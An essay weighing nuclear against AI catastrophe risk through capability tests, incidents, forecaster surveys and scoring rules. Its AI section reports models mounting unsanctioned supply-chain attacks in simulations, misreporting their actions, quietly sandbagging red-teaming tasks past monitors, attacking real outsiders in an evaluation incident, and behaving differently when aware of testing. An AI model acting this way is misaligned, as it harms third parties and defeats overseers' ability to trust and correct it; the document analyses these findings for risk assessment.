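| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

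Twelve successes in 12 runs would be surprising if the true success rate were below 78%, by the same 5% standard that gave the upper bound on the yearly chance of nuclear war. But this figure applies only to one network under AISI's conditions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that matter:

- **Safeguards:** AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public uses.
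- **Defenders:** the computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions.
- **Missing protections:** AISI turned off one group of Windows defenses because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- **A setup error:** a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
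- **Size:** the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

In some ways, the test may understate how well the models would do against real networks. Zero Energy had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that often give attackers a way in, and AISI thought that bigger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI said its results support that rating. OpenAI defines the level in two alternative ways. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the latter ability. For the former, the security firm Irregular ran tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's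 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra therefore still had a clear limit. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty are only a rough guide to what AI can do.

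Carlsmith's first premise requires AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking. It is no longer reasonable to treat dangerous capability as speculation, though a skeptic can still doubt that these systems would match people at persuasion, manufacturing or war.

### Acting outside instructions

AISI had told the models to break into Zero Energy, so their success is not evidence about whether they have unintended aims. Testers can only learn that by giving a system the opportunity to do something nobody asked for.

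AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a hacking evaluation, then checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so none of its actions reached a real system. AISI turned off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

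Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulations (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. AISI found that, in this test, it took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier, less capable OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

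OpenAI found problems in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and canceled a release planned for October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Kanchwala's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported its actions. Neither article shows how much worse the model was.

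Most of this misbehavior looks like excessive persistence at an assigned task. A model that attacks an outside project to finish a hacking exercise is still trying to finish the exercise. This fits the part of Carlsmith's argument that says gaining access and resources helps with almost any goal. But it doesn't show that the model has objectives that outlast the exercise, which his later premises seem to need.

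One finding is harder to explain by persistence. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The cause may be harmless, since OpenAI trains its models not to help with harmful hacking, and that training may also have affected legitimate work that resembles it. Even so, researchers who rely on a model to test other models need to know when it is performing below its ability.

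### Incidents on the live internet

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given several models the same hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

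After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. The company now treats unauthorized action by a model as a source of cyber harm even when no user intends harm. AISI links its September study to this incident and to others involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### How well safeguards work

The AISI tests with safeguards switched off can't show whether those safeguards would have held. For a system in normal use, the rate of successful attacks is

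P(attack succeeds) = P(model attempts it) × P(safeguards miss it, given an attempt) × P(it works, given that they miss it).

The 29.2% is an estimate of the first term in one set of scenarios. If safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, at most 0.3% of such runs would lead to a successful attack, compared with at most 14.6% if safeguards stopped half.

Other evidence concerns the second term. Kovacs reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance on safety tasks. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it "would likely be unable to catch" GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. In the July incident, AISI's agents were already acting against outsiders when the security team found them.

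Safeguards have also worked. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, and that the company said the model fell slightly short of its standard. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it.

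These examples establish that particular safeguards sometimes fail. They don't give an overall failure rate, because nobody can count the failures that went unnoticed.

### From a hacked network to a catastrophe

No test or incident has come close to killing 10% of humanity or permanently removing people from power. Control of one company's research network falls far short of either. To cause such a disaster, a system would probably have to spread, obtain money or computing power, and keep operating after people tried to stop it. Or it might attack something that millions of lives depend on, or help someone else do so.

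Researchers can test some of these steps separately, but no experiment can safely include the last one. A test in an isolated network also can't show how governments and companies would respond to a real emergency. In the cases so far, they responded quickly. AISI contained its agents, and OpenAI stopped some of its training. Optimists expect such responses to keep improving. Pessimists reply that future systems may be harder to detect, and that competing companies may not all stop. Both sides still rely on arguments about the future, much as they would have in 2021.

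### What weakens the evidence

The most serious limit on these results is that models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. According to Transformer, the research group Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, because of this test awareness, low rates of misbehavior in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

Good behavior in tests can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 100 test runs, a true misbehavior rate above 3% would be surprising. But if it behaved well in 90 of those runs because it recognized them as tests, only the other 10 are informative, and only a rate above 26% would be as surprising.

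OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also identified which evaluations it had built after training, because good behavior in a familiar kind of test is weaker evidence about new situations.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The targets in hacking exercises are usually fake, so a model that thinks it is in an exercise may attack anything it finds. The 29.2% might then overstate what GPT-6 Astra would do in ordinary work. But the agents in the July incident attacked real people and organizations, which is dangerous even if they mistook them for fake targets.

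Critics also object that testers choose scenarios likely to provoke bad behavior. They are right that 29.2% isn't the chance that GPT-6 Astra will attack someone on a given day. To estimate that chance, a forecaster would need to know how often similar situations arise in real use. Even rare situations could matter, because if one task in a million resembled the test, a model doing 100 million tasks a day would encounter 100 of them.

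Similar doubts apply to tests of capability. AISI has said that its ranges lack the active defenders of a well-protected network and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger defenses but no active defenders. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. These points make it uncertain how often the models would succeed against a well-run bank or power company, but they give little reason to doubt that the models have serious hacking ability.

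Test results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed. An estimate based on the older model would have been badly wrong within one generation, however carefully AISI had tested that model.

### How far the results should move an estimate

The behavioral tests bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. OpenAI has strong reasons to build models that follow instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. One would expect this if the premise is true, but it could also happen if the premise is false, because engineers often make mistakes that they later fix.

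Suppose, for illustration, that the test results are three times as likely if the third premise is true as if it is false. They would then raise Carlsmith's estimate for that premise from 40% to 67%. With his first two premises set to 100% and the last three unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 9.9% to 16.5%. The same results would raise Thorstad's estimate for the third premise from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Raising his estimate to 10% would take results about 111 times as likely if the premise were true as if it were false, and no test so far has produced evidence that strong.

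The tests also do little to resolve Kokotajlo and Thorstad's disagreement about premise 5, that a large failure would grow until humanity lost power. People can therefore have better evidence about today's systems and still disagree almost as much as before about the risk of extinction.

### Tests and near misses as evidence

AI tests and nuclear near misses are both evidence from events that stopped short of a catastrophe. The main advantage of tests is that researchers can repeat them. Barrett and colleagues had a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, from which to estimate how often a leader would launch on a false alarm. AISI had 122 runs of its challenge. Treating every rate as equally likely beforehand gives these results:

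| | Cases | Average estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader launches after a false alarm | 0 of 1 | 33% | 3–78% |
| Agent acts against real targets in AISI's challenge | 10 of 122 | 9% | 5–13% |

The AI estimate is much more precise than the nuclear one, but it averages over several models and covers only one challenge, with some filters disabled. Although the nuclear estimate is vague, in the rocket case actual leaders had to decide whether missiles were coming.

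Researchers can also vary a test to find out what affects the result, for example by restoring the safeguards, changing the instructions or running an older model in the same scenario. The closest nuclear counterpart is a war game, but the players know that nobody will die, which is the human equivalent of test awareness.

Near misses come from the system that would cause the disaster. The Soviet submarine off Cuba in 1962 carried a working nuclear torpedo, and an order to fire could have led directly to nuclear use. AISI's July incident had no comparably short path to mass death. Near misses are therefore the more relevant evidence about the less severe outcomes, but not about extinction.

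The July incident is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear near miss, because it was unplanned and affected outsiders. It also raises the question of whether luck or safeguards prevented worse harm. AISI's staff noticed the problem and contained it quickly, but more capable agents might have done serious damage before anyone noticed. Historians have debated the same question about nuclear near misses for decades but can't test their answers. AISI can rerun its challenge in an isolated copy of the internet with the filters on, though a model that detects the copy may behave differently.

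## Expert and forecaster surveys of both risks

Turning a near miss or a test result into a probability requires judgment. Surveys collect such judgments from many people, and many of the figures that donors quote for either risk come from them. If nuclear estimates are more robust than AI estimates, nuclear experts should agree more closely with outsiders than AI experts do, and their past forecasts should have been more accurate.

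### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the fairest comparison because its organizers asked about both risks in nearly the same words. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants gave their own probabilities, argued in teams, revised their answers and wrote up their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor later dismissed those reasons as speculation.

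Catastrophe had its usual meaning, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The AI figures come from a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
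| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Experts and superforecasters disagree less about the risk of nuclear catastrophe, where their estimates differ by a factor of two, than about AI catastrophe, where they differ by a factor of nearly six. This seems to support the common claim that nuclear estimates are more reliable. For extinction, the factors are almost the same, at 7.4 for nuclear war and 7.9 for AI. That small difference is not meaningful, because only 13 nuclear experts answered and their median is a single person's answer.

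The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that participants disagreed less about nuclear risk than about AI risk. Measured in percentage points, experts and superforecasters also disagree less about extinction from nuclear weapons (about 0.5 points apart) than about extinction from AI (2.6 points). But the ratio between their estimates is the better measure of robustness for a donor. A donor who switches from the experts' figure to the superforecasters' has to divide the estimated benefit of preventing extinction by seven or eight for either risk.

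Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. For AI, this is 25% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, so they disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, it is 7% and 2%, so much of the disagreement is about what would happen after a nuclear catastrophe. The teams' written reasons support this reading. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

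Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ sevenfold, but both groups put the risk from AI at just over five times the nuclear risk. AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI is 5.5 times nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear extinction, and the superforecasters' ratio is 5.1. The groups disagree about which risk is larger for catastrophe. The experts' estimate for AI is one and a half times their nuclear estimate, while the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one from AI.

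The ratio is probably stable because pessimism about one risk carries over to others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This general pessimism raises both estimates, so it cancels out when you divide one by the other. That is some reason to trust estimates of relative risk more than estimates of absolute risk, though both groups could still be wrong about the ratio in the same way.

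Experts and superforecasters also each gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only at the end of the tournament, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any catastrophic risk.

### Who answers, and the wording of the question

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. One reader commenting on the institute's announcement quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments for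 AI risk. This selection may have affected the nuclear estimates too. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's estimate of 0.1% for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a similar period.

Question wording can affect survey estimates far more than sampling does. The institute also asked members of the public about extinction. Their median answer was 5% when the question used percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly formed views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The institute had not tested either group, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change a median by a factor of several hundred.

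*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. People with strong concerns about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that nobody would score soon.

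The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them search for forecasting questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The two camps' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of 167. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about the field as a whole. No comparable exercise exists for people who disagree about nuclear extinction, but Ord's and Grilo's estimates are so far apart that one might produce an even larger factor.

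### Nuclear forecasts since 2022

Thirteen experts are too few to represent a field. Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They emailed 514 specialists, accepted only people with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree, and paid them for their time. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

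| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1–35% |

The medians differ by a factor of five, so the close agreement of 2022 did not hold with a larger sample and a different threshold. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 18.5% or more. Experts who gave high numbers cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low numbers cited the record since 1945, deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Much the same considerations divide people who attribute the outcomes of the near misses to luck from those who attribute them to safeguards.

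The superforecasters' figures from the two studies are also hard to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a median probability of 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 800 million people by 2050. In 2024 another group of superforecasters gave 1% for 10 million deaths by 2045. Adjusting for the shorter period lowers the first figure only to about 1.3%, so the less severe event received the lower probability when it should be at least as likely. The two groups may have shared few members, so perhaps no individual forecaster gave inconsistent answers. But an estimate can't be very robust if changing the panel affects it more than an 80-fold difference in the death toll.

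Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their English-language survey reached few experts from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, and few from governments or armed forces. People with government ties tended to give lower estimates and people in advocacy groups higher ones, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The study's best feature may be its shorter-range questions. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said that an invasion would more than double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. For fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people, the median estimates were a 5% chance and a tripling of the risk. By 2030 it will be clear which of these events occurred, which will test how well the experts predicted the conflicts but not how well they judged the chance of a conflict leading to nuclear catastrophe.

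A pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked about the steps themselves. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next:

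- 100 more deaths
- a nuclear alert by the adversary
- nuclear use by the adversary in its region
- nuclear use by the United States
- a nuclear attack on an American state

Participants' estimates of the chance that one of the China scenarios would reach its final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues illustrate the gap by imagining that the crisis happened once a second. One participant's estimates would then imply an attack on an American state after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

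Some of this spread comes from multiplication. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance ends up at 1 in 100,000, and someone who gives each 1% ends up at 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Disagreements compound the same way in Carlsmith's chain. At the bottom of the range, 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a quadrillion both effectively mean that the event won't happen. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities, even after the organizers had explained them.

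But the method explains only part of the disagreement. For each crisis, participants named between five and eight different routes as the most likely path to an attack on an American state. They typically gave the route they had named a 70% to 75% chance of being the one used if such an attack came, so they can't all be right. Expertise doesn't explain the disagreement either, since nuclear specialists gave neither higher nor lower estimates than forecasters did.

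Skilled forecasters do not always produce similar estimates. Kwong and colleagues note that in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, and the lowest was 4 million times smaller. The gap is about as wide as the one between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's figures for AI, even though the question covered only one city and one month and involved weapons that already existed.

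### AI forecasts in 2026

The tournament's AI figures are now out of date. Participants last updated their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their answers also depended heavily on how fast they expected AI to advance. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070, and AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

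The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

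| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate requires judging how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave the slow and rapid scenarios equal chances, and ignored everything in between, would estimate 6% by 2100. Uncertainty about which scenario is more likely is easier to reduce than most, because people can watch AI progress month by month. The models' results in mathematics and on the Zero Energy range, which came after the survey closed, make the slow scenario hard to believe. They don't establish the rapid one, which also requires AI to match people at physical work.

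Experts' estimates haven't risen since 2022, even though AI advanced much faster than most forecasters had expected. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, while the 2026 panel gave only 10% when told to assume it. The simplest explanation is that the 2022 sample contained more people who already worried about AI. If so, who takes part in a survey affects its results at least as much as three and a half years of evidence.

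Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters, the reverse of the usual pattern. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. The causes named most often were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. So people can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect it to do serious harm, just as they can expect nuclear weapons to be used without expecting nuclear winter.

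The two risks also overlap in the panel's answers. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought AI might kill people with nuclear weapons, among other means. A nuclear war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal could count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. Adding a nuclear estimate to an AI estimate may therefore count some wars twice, and donations to the two causes may fund efforts to prevent some of the same wars.

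### Track records

Only past nuclear forecasts are old enough to check over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits questions that Philip Tetlock put to specialists and other forecasters in 1988 and 1997. He asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which countries' borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years, and the answers were known by 2022.

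They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. On new nuclear powers, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so by less.

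This is evidence that nuclear expertise can improve a long-range forecast, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI. But it comes from a few dozen people, and it concerns which governments would build a bomb, which depends on factories and programs that experts can study years in advance. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had obtained a bomb by 2022 and disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out.

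There are far fewer forecasts of nuclear use itself. Williams and colleagues list the earlier expert surveys, and the tournament adds another. The last column shows each forecast as a constant yearly chance.

| Survey | Experts | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 4 | Use that kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4.5% | 0.6% |

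The 2005 figure comes from a survey by Senator Richard Lugar of specialists in nonproliferation and national security. No attack came in the following ten years, which is weak evidence that experts exaggerate, though people sometimes cite the survey as proof of it. Ten years without an attack were 80% likely if the true chance over the decade was 20%, and 98% likely if it was 2%, so the outcome favors the lower figure by only about 1.2 to 1. The instability of the estimates is a stronger reason to doubt them. The estimated yearly chance tripled between the first two surveys and then fell by nearly three-quarters, although the questions differ enough to explain part of that. All three figures lie within the range that Laplace's rule and the upper bound allow, so the experts may not have known much more than the length of the record.

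AI forecasters have a shorter record, but their error is clearer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by then. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
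|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than the forecasters expected, and this explains much of each result. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

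More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey question about the length of software tasks, measured in hours of human work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

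These results support the AI experts over the superforecasters on the speed of progress, which corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise. Someone whose low risk estimate depended on slow progress should raise it. But being right about test scores is little evidence of being right about whether people could keep control of advanced AI, so the results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction.

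Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks it examined, so a donor can't settle the disagreement over either cause by following whoever has been most accurate so far. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason to prefer a survey's median to any one expert's estimate.

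### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Better records might eventually show whose risk estimates to trust, but scores are poor at detecting the most important errors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure skill on very rare events. Two imaginary forecasters, Ann and Ben, illustrate the problem. Both are excellent on ordinary questions, but when an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, Ann correctly says 0.01% and Ben says 1%, a hundred times too high.

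If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster states f, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part is the same for everyone, so an error worsens a forecaster's expected score by (f − p)². Ben's exaggeration adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001 per question. Saying 69% when the true chance is 70% adds almost the same amount, (0.70 − 0.69)². This is so small that nobody examining Brier scores would notice that Ben overestimates disasters a hundredfold. Yet a donor who relied on Ben would overvalue preventing those disasters by the same factor.

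Other scoring rules help only a little. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. It penalizes Ben's error as much as an error of six or seven percentage points on the 70% question. The penalty is large mainly when someone calls an event nearly impossible and it then happens. If the rare event did occur, Ann's penalty would be 9.2 and Ben's 4.6, so the better forecaster would look worse.

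Errors in low estimates can also go unnoticed. Tetlock's forecasters answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Rounding a 4% risk down to zero worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0016, so we can't tell from the specialists' good scores whether they could distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.04% risk.

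Suppose that 2100 arrives without either catastrophe. The table shows how the 2022 medians would score.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.0144 | 0.0005 |

All four scores are excellent. The largest penalty, for the AI experts' 12%, is a small fraction of the superforecasters' 0.95 on the Mathematical Olympiad question. A forecaster could overstate both risks for a whole career and more than make up for it with a few good answers about elections or test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is about AI, but it applies equally to nuclear war, because a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate either risk.

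Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so organizers have tried reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict one another's forecasts and score well if they come close. In the 2022 tournament, people who did this well tended to give lower estimates of both risks. According to Hadshar, the AI experts as a whole gave median estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while the top fifth gave 3% and 0.24%. But that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and talk to each other a lot.

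In the 2024 nuclear survey, experts' skill at predicting their colleagues' answers was not consistently related to their own estimates of catastrophe. The third who were worst at guessing the expert median for nuclear catastrophe had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. But experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe. The first pattern may arise partly because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who believes the risk is 40% will probably guess a high median, and will score badly if the actual median is 5%, whether or not 40% is right.

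## Adjusting each estimate for the chance that its model is wrong

Grilo estimates the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. Neither estimate accounts for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. A donor who isn't sure the reasoning is sound needs a probability that includes that chance.

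*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) derives a formula for adjusting a risk estimate for the chance that its model is wrong. Its first author, Toby Ord, estimates a far higher nuclear risk than Grilo does.

### Two ways for a catastrophe to happen

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors can calculate that chance only by assuming that their own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and ¬A for its being flawed. The probability that the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound is P(X | A) × P(A). The probability that it happens and the argument is flawed is P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A). The argument must be one or the other, so the total is

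P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who finds the report convincing and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that if there is a flaw, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate.

Replacing P(A) with 1 − P(¬A) gives a version that shows which way doubt moves an estimate:

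P(X) = P(X | A) + P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)].

Doubt about an argument pulls its estimate toward the risk you would expect if the argument were flawed. A flaw could mean that the true risk is higher or lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. An estimate of 5% can move substantially in either direction.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work contains serious mistakes. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature*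 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying, which often don't change a paper's conclusion.

The paper distinguishes three places where an argument can fail:

- **Theory:** in the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
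- **Model:** in 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if all three parts hold up, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

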